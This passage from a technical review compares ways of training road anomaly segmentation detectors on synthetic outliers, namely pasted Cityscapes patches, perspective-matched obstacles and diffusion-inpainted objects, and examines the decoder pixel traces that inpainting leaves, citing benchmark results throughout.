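| Squares | 45.7% / 25.4% | 18.2% / 67.9% |
| Squares, refined | 62.5% / 13.8% | 34.8% / 47.8% |
| Polygons | 61.9% / 13.3% | 35.9% / 44.8% |
| Polygons, refined | 70.9% / 10.9% | 38.1% / 42.6% |

Unrefined squares were no better than void regions. Tu and colleagues think the head learned the square shape, which is useless on real objects. If so, the detector learned an insertion cue, which polygons and refinement both make less reliable. Polygons vary the outline, and refinement stops counting part of the square as unknown, so the outline no longer matches the label.

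But the changes also affect what is inside the patch. Corner points are common on objects and rare on smooth asphalt, so trimming the patch to them removes bland areas that would have been mislabeled, as does refinement. Cleaner labels could therefore explain much of the gain, and the table doesn't show how much comes from the patch's shape.

### Which cues remain

Restyling and SLEEG leave the network with quite different evidence. This table shows which cues could help it predict the label "unknown" during training:

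| Cue | Plain COCO objects | Restyled COCO objects | SLEEG patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign style | Yes | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Unfamiliar category | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Out of place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generator's pixel trace | No | Possibly | No |

SLEEG mostly removes the style difference between patch and background because both come from Cityscapes, though two Cityscapes images can still differ in light and exposure. The bigger change is that everything in a SLEEG patch belongs in a street, so the network can't fit the labels by recognising unfamiliar things. It has to use the seam, the break in context, or both.

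Refinement favours context because it selects the pixels that fit badly. But it ignores the pixels that fit well instead of labelling them as known. Training therefore includes no examples of seams around objects the network should accept, and nothing discourages the network from treating every seam as a sign of an outlier.

In effect, SLEEG trains on the known-object control with the labels reversed. It learns to flag inserted street objects, at least where they don't fit, so it should do badly on that control. If it still finds real unknown objects, failing the control doesn't by itself mean a detector is useless on real roads.

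It does find them, at least on streets that resemble Cityscapes. These are the results that Tu and colleagues list for the hidden Fishyscapes images:

| Detector | Source of outliers | Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Static, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEG | Cityscapes | 59.7% / 6.7% | 68.9% / 10.5% |
| RPL | COCO | 54.0% / 2.3% | 96.0% / 0.5% |
| PEBAL | COCO | 44.2% / 7.6% | 92.4% / 1.7% |
| DenseHybrid | ADE20K | 43.9% / 6.2% | 72.3% / 5.5% |

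SLEEG has the highest AP on real obstacles and the lowest on the pasted ones in Static. Tu and colleagues argue that the other detectors had an advantage on Static because they were trained with objects from COCO and ADE20K, which contain the same sorts of objects. Another possible explanation is that the pasted objects, which come from ordinary photographs, still differ in style from the street scenes after blending. Detectors trained on COCO objects could use that difference, while nothing in SLEEG's training rewarded learning it.

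SLEEG has no such lead on web photographs. Its AP on RoadAnomaly was 38.1%, below PEBAL's 45.1%. On RoadAnomaly21 its AP was 52.7%, slightly above PEBAL's 49.1% but far below the 78.0% of a DenseHybrid version trained on three street datasets. Like the restyled COCO objects, SLEEG did best where the test camera matched Cityscapes. If a style shortcut had been the main weakness of COCO objects, removing it should have helped on web photographs too.

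Shoeb and colleagues point out that methods use such different outlier datasets that the effect of the choice is hard to judge. Tu and colleagues made one fairly direct comparison by training DenseHybrid on SLEEG's patches. On the public Lost and Found images, DenseHybrid reached 60.5% AP with the refined patches, compared with 63.8% in its original paper with ADE20K content. Its FPR95 was about three times as high, at 18.6% compared with 6.1%. Patches taken only from street scenes therefore came close on AP, but they gave no advantage over outside objects and left the hardest obstacles harder to find. SLEEG itself reached 70.9% AP with the same patches, so much of its lead must come from its head and loss. Tu and colleagues did not rerun the ADE20K version, so other training details may also have differed.

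### Street objects as small obstacles

Both methods still paste objects at random positions, and neither matches an object's size to its distance. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020), from the group that collected RoadAnomaly, addresses these cues, again with objects from Cityscapes. The method cuts out people, vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs, keeps those between 10 and 150 pixels in size with an area of 100 to 5,000 pixels, and pastes them onto the road, so a distant bus becomes a small obstacle a few metres ahead.

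Lis and colleagues address an easier problem than most work on anomaly segmentation because they look only at the drivable area and count anything there that isn't road surface as an obstacle. A pasted car is therefore a correct example of an obstacle, even though cars are a known class. Training ignores everything off the road.

The full detector compares the photograph with a copy in which another network has painted over the road surface. Removing this comparison and retraining lowered AP on the Lost and Found test photographs only slightly, from 82.3% to 81.9%. Most of the performance on these photographs evidently came from training on the pasted street objects.

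On Lost and Found, the detector scored 82.3%, against 77.9% for the entropy detector by Chan and colleagues, which had been trained on COCO photographs. On RoadObstacle21, the COCO-trained detector led by 85.1% to 67.5%. Lis and colleagues suggest that outside objects help when the test obstacles resemble them, as the colourful ones in RoadObstacle21 do, but don't necessarily help a detector to generalise. The same explanation could account for the gain from restyling in the Bosch study.

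### Matching size to distance

In the 2020 training images, a pasted object could be any size at any distance. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*. On a flat road, the width in pixels of an object one metre wide depends only on how far below the horizon it stands:

$$P=\frac{d\,\cos\theta}{H}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel rows below the horizon, $H$ is the height of the camera in metres and $\theta$ is the angle at which it tilts relative to the road. With a level camera 1.5 metres above the road, a spot 300 rows below the horizon has a scale of 200 pixels per metre. At 60 rows below the horizon, the scale is 40 pixels per metre.

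Lis and colleagues want obstacles that appear to be between 0.25 and 0.55 metres in size. This corresponds to a cut-out of 50 to 110 pixels at a nearer position and 10 to 22 pixels at a farther one. They pick objects that already have the right size in pixels, whatever their real size, and never rescale them, because rescaling leaves its own artifacts. They place the objects on a grid with points 3.5 metres apart along the road and one metre apart across it, shifting each point slightly at random.

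They compared this with the earlier random pasting, using one network that receives the scale $P$ as an extra input and one that doesn't. F1 is calculated here over whole obstacles instead of pixels, and is high only when a detector finds most obstacles and raises few false alarms. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Scale as input | Pasted objects | RoadObstacle21, F1 / AP | Lost and Found, F1 / AP |
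|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Random size and place | 56.1% / 77.1% | 52.4% / 82.1% |
| Yes | Matched to distance | 67.1% / 75.2% | 68.6% / 87.4% |
| No | Random size and place | 43.7% / 73.3% | 48.5% / 74.5% |
| No | Matched to distance | 52.5% / 70.6% | 63.5% / 86.0% |

Matching object size to distance raised F1 by 9 to 16 points in all four comparisons. The results without the scale input are less certain, because F1 on RoadObstacle21 varied by almost seven points between runs. All the cut-outs come from the same collection, with the same sharp edges and camera style, so neither seams nor style can explain the gain. It could come from the match between size and distance, the positions, or the range of sizes, because all three changed together.

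AP fell slightly on RoadObstacle21. Lis and colleagues observed that networks trained on random sizes often cover more of each large object but miss small ones and produce small false alarms. The extra pixels on large objects raise AP, while F1 counts whole objects, so missing a crate lowers it even if the crate covers few pixels.

The range of sizes depends on an assumption about what will lie on the road. On public validation images, training obstacles of 0.1 to 0.3 metres gave the best F1 for Lost and Found, and those of 0.5 to 0.9 metres gave the best F1 for RoadObstacle21. Lis and colleagues suspect that these are the typical sizes of the objects in each dataset, and they chose the range in between as a compromise. One benefit they show is that the detector ignores leaves close to the car, which look too small at that distance to be a threat. A brick in the same place is also smaller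 than any training obstacle, so the detector could learn to ignore it too.

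## Inpainting objects with a diffusion model

Pasting starts with an existing picture of an object, which must then be made to fit the street image. A diffusion model can instead paint a new object directly into the image, guided by the surrounding pixels, so the object's style, lighting and outline should all match the scene. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a pipeline called POC that does this. It also compares the two methods directly by training three detectors once with pasted objects and once with inpainted ones, keeping all other settings unchanged.

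### How a diffusion model fills a hole

A diffusion model learns to estimate random noise added to photographs. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains.

Doing this for every pixel is slow, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) compresses the image first. An encoder turns the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the diffusion network works only on that grid. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a family of open models, uses this design. Its latent has an eighth of the image's height and width, so a 512 by 512 pixel crop becomes a 64 by 64 grid.

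*FreeInpaint* (2025) gives the formulas. The noisy latent at step $t$ is

$$\mathbf{z}_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{z}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{z}_0$ is the clean latent, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$, the clean latent has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$ the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, so hardly anything of the image is left.

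An inpainting model gets three more inputs, and its training minimises

$$\lVert\boldsymbol{\epsilon}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{z}_t,t,\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z}^m,\mathbf{M}')\rVert^2$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $\mathbf{c}$ is the text prompt in numerical form, $\mathbf{M}'$ is the mask of the region to fill, shrunk to the size of the latent, and $\mathbf{z}^m$ is the latent of the street image with that region blanked out. The prompt determines what the model paints. Because $\mathbf{z}^m$ encodes the rest of the scene, the network can match its light, colours and perspective.

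The diffusion model generates the object, its outline and the strip of road beside it together, so there is no cut-out edge and no rim of old background. But the decoder computes every pixel of the crop, including those outside the mask, so fine textures can change slightly. The decoder may also leave its own trace in the pixels.

### The POC pipeline

De Jorge and colleagues combined two ready-made models. One is an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion. The other is GSAM (Grounded-Segment-Anything), which outlines whatever a text prompt names. The pipeline has five steps:

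1. Find a valid region. GSAM outlines "the road", and the program picks a region of random size and position inside it.
2. Inpaint. The program crops a square around the region, and Stable Diffusion fills the region from the prompt "A good photo of" followed by the object's name.
3. Label. GSAM looks for the named object in the crop and outlines it. On the full image it often outlined the wrong thing.
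4. Reject failures. If GSAM can't find the object, the program discards the image.
5. Blend the object into the original photograph with a soft mask.

Birds may appear anywhere, but every other object goes on the road. To check whether this makes the images more realistic, the group showed people pairs of images, one with an object placed on the road and one with an object placed at random. People preferred the image with the object on the road in 43% of cases and the one with random placement in 18%, and had no clear preference in 39%. The difference is modest partly because road fills so much of a Cityscapes image that many random positions are also on the road. The model also paints a different object in each position, which adds noise to the comparison.

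POC controls object size less well. The model paints a bird much smaller than a garbage bin in the same region, but it tends to fill the region. An object's size therefore depends largely on the random size of the region. Unlike the method of Lis and colleagues, POC has no rule for matching size to distance.

Rejecting failures matters because a diffusion model doesn't always paint the object described in the prompt. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes two failures. The model can leave the region empty, or it can paint another car where the new object should replace one. Without a check, asphalt or a car would enter the training data labeled "unknown".

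A newer generator isn't necessarily better for inpainting outliers. The COinCO dataset replaces objects in images with inpainted ones, some meant to suit the scene and some not. Stable Diffusion 2, which Naver's released code for POC also uses, succeeded with 77% of the unsuitable objects. The newer FLUX-fill succeeded with only 30%, because developers optimise such models to produce plausible scenes. This could also make it harder to inpaint unknown objects on a road, which are often implausible.

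The last step undoes most of the unwanted changes in the crop. It uses the AnomalyMix formula, with the inpainted version in place of the pasted object and GSAM's outline, softened by a Gaussian blur, as the mask. The seam is much easier to hide than in pasting, because the mask mixes the original asphalt around a laptop with the model's version of the same asphalt instead of with an object from another photograph. The blurred rim also keeps some of the shadow or reflection next to the object, though it would cut off a long shadow. Gao and colleagues object that a small inpainted region can still be inconsistent with the rest of the image.

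The group also tried running the whole image through a generative model again to smooth out remaining differences. In a second human study, this made no significant difference in 71% of cases and introduced artifacts that clearly reduced realism in 25%. People preferred the result in only 4%. Small changes to lettering were especially noticeable, and one legible shop sign became unreadable. InstructPix2Pix, an editing model that follows written instructions, did even worse. When instructed to add a cat or a dog to the road, it tended to replace something already there, such as the Mercedes star on the recording car.

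### Training the same detectors on pasted and inpainted objects

For the main experiment, de Jorge and colleagues took three detectors that normally train on pasted COCO objects: RPL, Mask2Anomaly and RbA. They kept each detector's original code and default settings and replaced only the outlier data. The inpainting prompts used the class names of the pasted COCO objects. POC made three versions of each Cityscapes training image, about 8,900 in all, but the number of training steps stayed the same.

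The table shows AP after training on pasted objects and then after training on inpainted ones. All four test sets contain only real objects.

| Test set | RPL | Mask2Anomaly | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 58.4% → 69.2% | 64.5% → 73.0% | 70.9% → 78.9% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 94.3% → 92.3% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 98.2% → 98.4% |
| RoadAnomaly | 59.2% → 64.2% | 78.9% → 78.0% | 83.4% → 83.0% |
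| RoadAnomaly21 | 78.3% → 68.0% | 94.7% → 92.1% | 91.1% → 89.4% |

On Lost and Found, AP rose by 8 to 11 points for all three detectors. The false positive rate (FPR95) also fell, from 3.2% to 1.6% for RPL, from 13.1% to 9.2% for Mask2Anomaly and from 8.7% to 3.3% for RbA. Accuracy on the known Cityscapes classes was practically the same with either kind of outlier.

The other three test sets show no consistent gain. Restyled COCO objects and SLEEG's Cityscapes patches also did best on Lost and Found, where the camera matches Cityscapes. Inpainted objects take on the look of the surrounding Cityscapes image, so the same two explanations apply. Either the model can no longer rely on a difference in style to detect outliers, or the inpainted objects match the test images more closely. The lack of a consistent gain on web photographs again favours the second explanation.

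Placement is another possible explanation. POC puts nearly all objects on the road, where the Lost and Found obstacles are. When Bikandi and colleagues changed how DenseHybrid pastes objects, restricting them to the area below the horizon gave the largest gain in AP. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 are also on the road, but AP there was already above 94%, which left little room for improvement. The comparison doesn't include a run that pastes COCO cut-outs into the road regions POC selects, which would separate the effect of placement from that of painting.

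Realism seems to matter little for training. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, also inpainted objects into Cityscapes images and trained RbA on them. They used either all 23,040 automatically generated images or 656 hand-picked ones that looked realistic. AP on web photographs was 84.8% with the full set and 84.9% with the realistic one, compared with 85.3% for pasted COCO objects and 78.4% without outliers. A larger version of the network reached 88.6% with the full set, 88.0% with the realistic set and 88.7% with pasted objects. The realistic set was 35 times smaller than the full one, which could have cancelled out a benefit from realism. (They call the test set RoadAnomaly21, but it may have been RoadAnomaly, because their figures without outliers, 78.4% AP and 11.8% FPR95, match those of de Jorge and colleagues for RbA on that set.)

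### The drop on RoadAnomaly21

When inpainted objects replaced pasted ones, RPL's AP on RoadAnomaly21 fell by ten points and its FPR95 rose from 18.1% to 46.8%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the photographs in RoadAnomaly21 differ too much from Cityscapes for more realistic training objects to help.

They have two pieces of evidence that domain shift harms detection. POC can also make test images, so they inpainted the same 25 types of unknown object into held-out images from three street datasets. Cityscapes-POC matches the training images, IDD-POC shows Indian roads, and ACDC-POC shows fog, rain, snow and darkness. These are the AP values after training on inpainted COCO classes:

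| Detector | Cityscapes-POC | IDD-POC | ACDC-POC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 94.3% | 90.0% | 81.2% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 94.7% | 89.1% | 72.0% |
| RbA | 95.8% | 89.1% | 61.1% |

AP falls as the streets become less familiar, even though the types of object stay the same. When the group plotted the anomaly scores of known and unknown pixels separately, unknown pixels scored very high on every test set. The scores of known pixels rose on the unfamiliar sets, including ACDC-POC, RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21. The main problem was therefore false alarms on known classes. For example, Mask2Anomaly gave high scores to the night sky in an ACDC image and to an unusual off-road car in an IDD image.

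This is good evidence that domain shift lowers AP, but it doesn't explain why RPL did worse with inpainted objects than with pasted ones, since both versions were tested on the same photographs. On ACDC-POC, where the streets are also unfamiliar, inpainted training data raised RPL's AP from 65.4% to 81.2%, though it may have helped that the same generator made the training and test objects. RPL also gained five points on RoadAnomaly, whose photographs come from the web like those of RoadAnomaly21.

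Chance may be part of the explanation, because the RoadAnomaly21 figures probably come from only ten images. The code released by Naver uses the evaluation sets that come with Mask2Anomaly. On the RoadAnomaly21 set, Mask2Anomaly trained on pasted objects had an AP of 94.7% and an FPR95 of 3.3%. Gao and colleagues report nearly the same values, 94.5% and 3.3%, for the ten public images, but 88.7% and 14.6% for the hidden ones. With so few images, many false alarms in one of them could change the result by several percentage points.

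The version of RPL trained on pasted objects also seems weaker than the published one. Its AP, 78.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and 59.2% on RoadAnomaly, is close to what Liu and colleagues measured when they left out their unedited COCO photographs. When they included those photographs, RPL had a higher AP on both sets than it did with inpainted objects. Ordinary photographs of objects in their own surroundings may therefore be more useful for unfamiliar cameras than objects painted into Cityscapes.

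### Testing each kind of training on the other kind of object

The POC test sets contain inpainted objects, so they can be used to test a detector trained on pasted ones. Fishyscapes Static allows the reverse, because its test objects are pasted. Together, these tests give the most direct evidence so far on whether detectors learn to recognize the seams left by pasting.

| Detector | Static (pasted), trained on pasted | Static (pasted), trained on inpainted | Cityscapes-POC (inpainted), trained on pasted | Cityscapes-POC (inpainted), trained on inpainted |
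|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 89.6% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.4% | 87.0% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| RbA | 72.2% | 77.6% | 92.9% | 95.8% |

Training on pasted objects raised Mask2Anomaly's AP on Cityscapes-POC from 35.4% to 93.9%, and RPL's from 13.8% to 88.4%. No object in Cityscapes-POC has an edge from another photograph, so a detector that had learned only what pasted edges look like should score about as low there as one without any outlier training. Most of what these detectors learned from pasting must therefore also apply to objects that were not pasted.

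The results on Static, where the test objects are pasted, are more surprising. RPL and RbA each gained more than five points there when they trained on inpainted objects instead of cut-out COCO objects. If detectors relied mainly on pasting seams, training on pasted objects should have given them a clear advantage on this test set. RPL gained almost as much on Static (5.5 points) as on Cityscapes-POC (5.9 points), so it hardly mattered whether the training and test objects had been inserted in the same way.

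Mask2Anomaly is a partial exception. Its AP was 1.3 points higher on Static when it was trained with pasted objects and 0.8 points higher on Cityscapes-POC when it was trained with inpainted ones, as we would expect if it had learned to detect seams. But these differences are small, and de Jorge and colleagues don't report how much AP varies between training runs.

These results rule out pure seam detection, but a detector could still use a cue that both kinds of insertion share. In both, a foreign object interrupts the road, often at an odd size, and the texture changes abruptly at its border. Blum and colleagues softened the edges of the objects in Static, and POC blurs its masks, while AnomalyMix leaves hard edges. A detector trained on inpainted objects may therefore also have learned to detect soft edges, which would help it on Static. A detector could also rely partly on seams and partly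 on unfamiliar content and still score well on both test sets.

### Known objects in the POC test sets

De Jorge and colleagues recognised that a detector could do well on their test sets by flagging everything synthetic. They therefore also inpainted known objects (cars, buses, motorcycles, bicycles, riders and people), whose pixels again count as known.

This control is stricter than the one in Fishyscapes Web, where the known objects weren't randomly placed and colour-matched like the web objects. POC uses the same generator, form of prompt, kind of region and blending for a car as for a crocodile. A detector can't distinguish them by style, edges or pixel artifacts, though it could still use differences in shape or size.

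The results give one AP for everything, with no separate score for the inpainted cars. If all 25 unknown types and all six known classes appeared equally often and covered the same area, unknown objects would make up 25/31, or 81%, of the inserted pixels. A detector that gave every inserted pixel the same high score, and everything else a low one, would then have an AP of about 81%. The detectors trained on inpainted COCO classes reached 94% to 96% on Cityscapes-POC, even though every inpainted object in their training was labeled "unknown". Under these assumptions, they must have scored most unknown objects higher than the inpainted cars and people. The calculation would show much less if the known objects were rarer or smaller. If they covered only 5% of the inserted pixels, the same detector that scores all inserted pixels equally would reach 95%.

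Loiseau and colleagues inpainted cars into Cityscapes images and compared how segmentation networks responded to them, to real cars and to inpainted unknown objects. The responses to inpainted cars were close to those for real cars and far from those for unknown objects. These were ordinary networks that had never trained on outliers, so the experiment shows that inpainting alone doesn't make such networks respond to a car as if it were an unknown object. A detector that has learned to link inpainting with the label "unknown" might behave differently.

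Inpainted objects seem to be a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking such networks. Loiseau and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty about inpainted unknown objects and about the real ones in RoadAnomaly21, and found a correlation of 0.94 across networks. For detection scores such as FPR95, the correlation was about 0.8 with the hand-picked realistic images and somewhat lower with all images, so realism made more difference in testing than in training.

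### Training on 25 other types of object

De Jorge and colleagues also trained the detectors on a second inpainted set, which used the 25 object types from the POC test sets instead of the COCO classes. They chose objects that could plausibly appear on a street, such as strollers, wheelie bins, dumped mattresses and a cement mixer. Twelve of the 25 are animals, including a llama, a crocodile and an alligator.

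This set contains exactly the same object types as the POC test sets, but on Cityscapes-POC it gave the best results only for Mask2Anomaly (95.8%, against 94.7% with COCO classes). RPL and RbA did about a point better with the COCO classes. If the detectors had mainly memorised their training categories, all three should have done best with the matching set. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the variety of the COCO set, which they count as 80 object types, made up for the mismatch.

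This agrees with the result for PEBAL, where a single pasted category provided most of the gain. Neither result shows whether the detectors respond to unfamiliar content or to the insertion.

With the 25 types, RPL reached an AP of 74.2% on Lost and Found, Mask2Anomaly 68.8% and RbA 76.7%, all well above their results with pasted COCO objects. On the two sets of web photographs, AP was higher with the 25 types than with inpainted COCO classes in all six comparisons. RPL reached 78.2% on RoadAnomaly21, about the same as with pasted objects, so the earlier drop to 68.0% can't be an inevitable effect of inpainting. A list with so many animals may have helped because animals are common in these photographs. Mask2Anomaly reached its best AP on RoadAnomaly, 82.3%, but its FPR95 was 36.7%, twice as high as with pasted objects.

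### Recognising real animals after training on inpainted ones

In anomaly segmentation, every inserted object has the same label, so a network never has to learn what a sheep looks like. In another experiment, De Jorge and colleagues inpainted six kinds of animal into Cityscapes images, gave each its own class, and trained ordinary segmentation networks on these six classes plus the 19 known ones. These networks had to learn what each animal looks like, and were then tested on real photographs of the animals from Pascal VOC. As with the household products of Dwibedi and colleagues, cues that an object was inserted don't help a network tell one category from another, and the test photographs contain no inserted objects.

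The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap by the total area that either covers, then averages over the classes. The group compared three networks: DeepLabv3+, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and Segmenter, which uses a transformer. In another version of the training data, Stable Diffusion generated each animal in a separate image, and the group pasted either the whole image or a cropped part of it into the street scene. The table gives the better result of these two pasting methods. Its last column shows how well networks trained on Cityscapes images with nothing inserted recognise known classes, such as cars and people, in Pascal photographs.

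| Network | Animals, trained on real Pascal photographs | Animals, trained on inpainted animals | Animals, trained on generated and pasted animals | Known classes, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 80.6 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 42.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.4 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 70.5 |
| Segmenter | 94.8 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 79.9 |

A network can evidently learn what real objects look like from inpainted ones. Segmenter did almost as well when trained on inpainted animals as on real photographs, and inpainting known classes too raised its result on animals to 93.1. It also outperformed GSAM, which produced the training outlines but reached only 75.1 on the Pascal animals. GSAM's task is easier in the POC pipeline, where it receives only the crop and is told which object to look for.

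Pretraining probably helped Segmenter, whose layers had already trained on a large version of ImageNet that includes many animals. That can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt had the same advantage and reached only 65.5.

Inpainting also beat generating animals separately and pasting them in, by ten points for Segmenter and by two to four for the other networks. Both methods used Stable Diffusion to make the animals and GSAM to outline them, so they differ mainly in the animals' surroundings. In the separately generated images, the animals also often had an unrealistic size or position, and some prompts for a dog produced a collage of many small dogs.

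DeepLabv3+ reached only about 30, but the inpainted animals aren't the only cause. The same network also did poorly on real cars and people in Pascal photographs after training on unedited street images. Pascal photographs look very different from Cityscapes, and DeepLabv3+ performs badly under that change. It was also clearly worse than the other two networks on web photographs of animals on roads, where the setting is more familiar. The group suspects that networks that generalise well learn useful features from generated images, while weaker ones overfit to "brittle patterns" in them.

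If that is right, the effect of inpainted outliers depends on the network as well as on the images. Of the three detectors in the main comparison, only RPL uses DeepLabv3+, and RPL is the one that lost ten points on RoadAnomaly21. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one such detector and probably ten test photographs.

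## Pixel traces that diffusion inpainting leaves

A decoder computes the pixels of an inpainted object, while the pixels of the street around it come from a camera. If a network can detect the difference, inpainting has replaced a visible insertion cue with an invisible one. Most of the evidence on whether networks can do this comes from image forensics, where researchers train them to recognise generated or edited pictures.

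### Why decoding changes pixels that look the same

Most versions of Stable Diffusion compress each 8 by 8 block of pixels, which has 192 colour values, into four numbers in the latent. These can record colour and coarse texture, but not the random grain that a camera sensor adds to each pixel.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, work out the consequence. If a decoder has learned to minimise the squared error, its best output for a latent $\mathbf{z}$ is the average of all the images $\mathbf{x}$ that share that latent. The law of total variance then gives

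$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z}])+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z})]$$

The decoder reproduces the first term on the right and loses the second. Suppose the brightness of some asphalt has a variance of 25 from its texture and 4 from sensor noise. If the latent captures all of the texture and none of the noise, the photograph has a variance of 29 and the decoded copy has a variance of 25. Nobody would see the difference, because the noise has a standard deviation of only two brightness levels out of 255. But an object of 20,000 pixels has enough samples for a network to measure it.

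Real autoencoders also train with other losses, and their decoders add some invented fine detail. Even so, Nebioglu and colleagues found the largest reconstruction errors in the images with the most fine detail, with a correlation of about 0.94 for each of three model families. They also found a grid-like pattern in the frequencies of inpainted images. Inpainting also changes pixels outside the edited region, which account for 43% of the total pixel change.

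### What forensic detectors respond to

A network can learn this trace without seeing any generated content. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, passed 179,257 photographs through an autoencoder, without denoising, and trained a classifier to separate the originals from the copies. The classifier then recognised 99.3% of images from Stable Diffusion variants and 98.5% of those from Midjourney, a commercial generator, and wrongly flagged fewer than one photograph in a thousand. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the copies look the same as the originals but resemble generated images in their frequencies.

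Training on only 1,000 photographs and their copies was enough to detect 83% of generated images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When Rajan and colleagues trained on abstract computer graphics instead of photographs, the classifier still detected nearly all Stable Diffusion images, but it also flagged 15% of real photographs as generated. The trace therefore depends little on what the picture shows, but it does depend on the autoencoder. The classifier trained on photographs recognised only 9.6% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose latent has 16 numbers per cell.

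Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors of inpainted images rely on this trace. They made two inpainted versions of each of 30,000 photographs, 12,041 of them from Cityscapes. One version was the inpainter's full output, and the other had the original pixels restored outside the mask. The accuracy of Corvi2023, a detector of generated images, fell from 94.2% on the full output to 55.4% on the restored version (guessing would give 50%). The accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%.

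Further variants show what Corvi2023 was responding to:

| Image | Share that Corvi2023 called fake |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, nothing painted | 91% |
| Full inpainter output | 89% |
| The same, with the original object put back | 88% |
| Painted region in the original photograph | 11% |
| Output of RePaint, an inpainter without an autoencoder | 10% |

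Replacing the inpainted content with real content barely changed the response, while restoring the background removed most of it. The group calculated that the autoencoder alone accounts for 97% of the change in the background's frequencies.

POC resembles the restored version because it keeps the original photograph outside the object and its blurred rim. Restoring the background removes the trace only from the background, since the object still consists of decoded pixels. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed Corvi2023 only the inpainted region, its accuracy was about 75% in both versions. These detectors give one verdict per image, and half of the edits cover less than about 4% of the image, so they can easily miss a trace inside the object. An anomaly detector, by contrast, scores every pixel separately.

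### Finding the edited region

In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested networks that mark edited pixels. They used six generators to make about 272,000 edited versions of 3,124 COCO photographs. In some versions they copied only the masked region back into the photograph, and in others they kept the entire decoded image. Some masks covered an object, and others were random rectangles, which the generator filled without a text prompt.

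The table gives pixel-level F1 scores, which are high only if a method finds most of the edited pixels and wrongly marks few others. The last row shows MMFusion after further training on fully decoded images.

| Method | Region copied back, object / random mask | Whole image decoded, object / random mask |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.22 / 0.08 |
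| MMFusion | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.20 / 0.06 |
| MMFusion, fine-tuned | not reported | 0.71 / 0.77 |

CAT-Net did slightly better on random rectangles than on objects, so it evidently doesn't need an object to find an edit. But it specialises in traces of JPEG compression, and COCO photographs are JPEG files, so it may be detecting the absence of those traces in the inpainted region. Cityscapes images come in a lossless format, so this cue should be weaker there.

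Decoding the whole image hid the edit from all three methods, but fine-tuning largely restored MMFusion's performance, so the inpainted content must still differ from the reconstructed surroundings. The difference was harder to detect with Stable Diffusion 2, the model in POC's released code, where the fine-tuned MMFusion scored only 0.48 on object masks and 0.39 on random masks.

Networks fine-tuned only on object masks learned a cue other than the pixel trace. In one example, TruFor missed a repainted rectangle in the background and marked an untouched tennis racket, apparently because it had learned that edits happen to prominent objects. Networks may therefore rely on more obvious cues instead of the trace when the training data contains both.

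### How well the trace predicts the label

For an anomaly detector in training, the usefulness of the trace depends on which decoded pixels end up in the street image. Take an unknown object of 20,000 pixels, painted inside a 512 by 512 crop of a Cityscapes image:

| What the program copies back | Decoded pixels | Share of them labelled "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| The object, with a hard mask | 20,000 | 100% |
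| The object, with a soft mask | about 22,600 | about 89% |
| The whole crop | 262,144 | 7.6% |
| The whole image, decoded | 2,097,152 | 1.0% |

With a hard mask, the inpainting trace and the label cover exactly the same pixels, so a network could fit the training data perfectly by detecting only the trace.

A soft mask hides the seam but changes the decoder's trace only at the rim. The table assumes a roughly round object and a blur that reaches five pixels beyond its outline, which adds about 2,600 known pixels with a partial trace. Where the mask has the value $m$, a fraction $1-m$ of the sensor noise remains, so the noise variance is $(1-m)^2$ times the original. At the outline, where $m$ is about 0.5, the variance falls from 4 to 1. The trace therefore extends slightly past the edge of the label, but it still identifies the object well.

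Copying back the whole crop is a much bigger change, because more than nine in ten decoded pixels are then ordinary street with a known label. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a pipeline of this kind, which places the inpainted frames directly back into the original image. The network can still use the trace to rule out everything outside the crop, which is certain to be known, but it has to find the object inside the crop by other means. However, the decoder's unwanted changes, for instance to lane markings, stay in the image.

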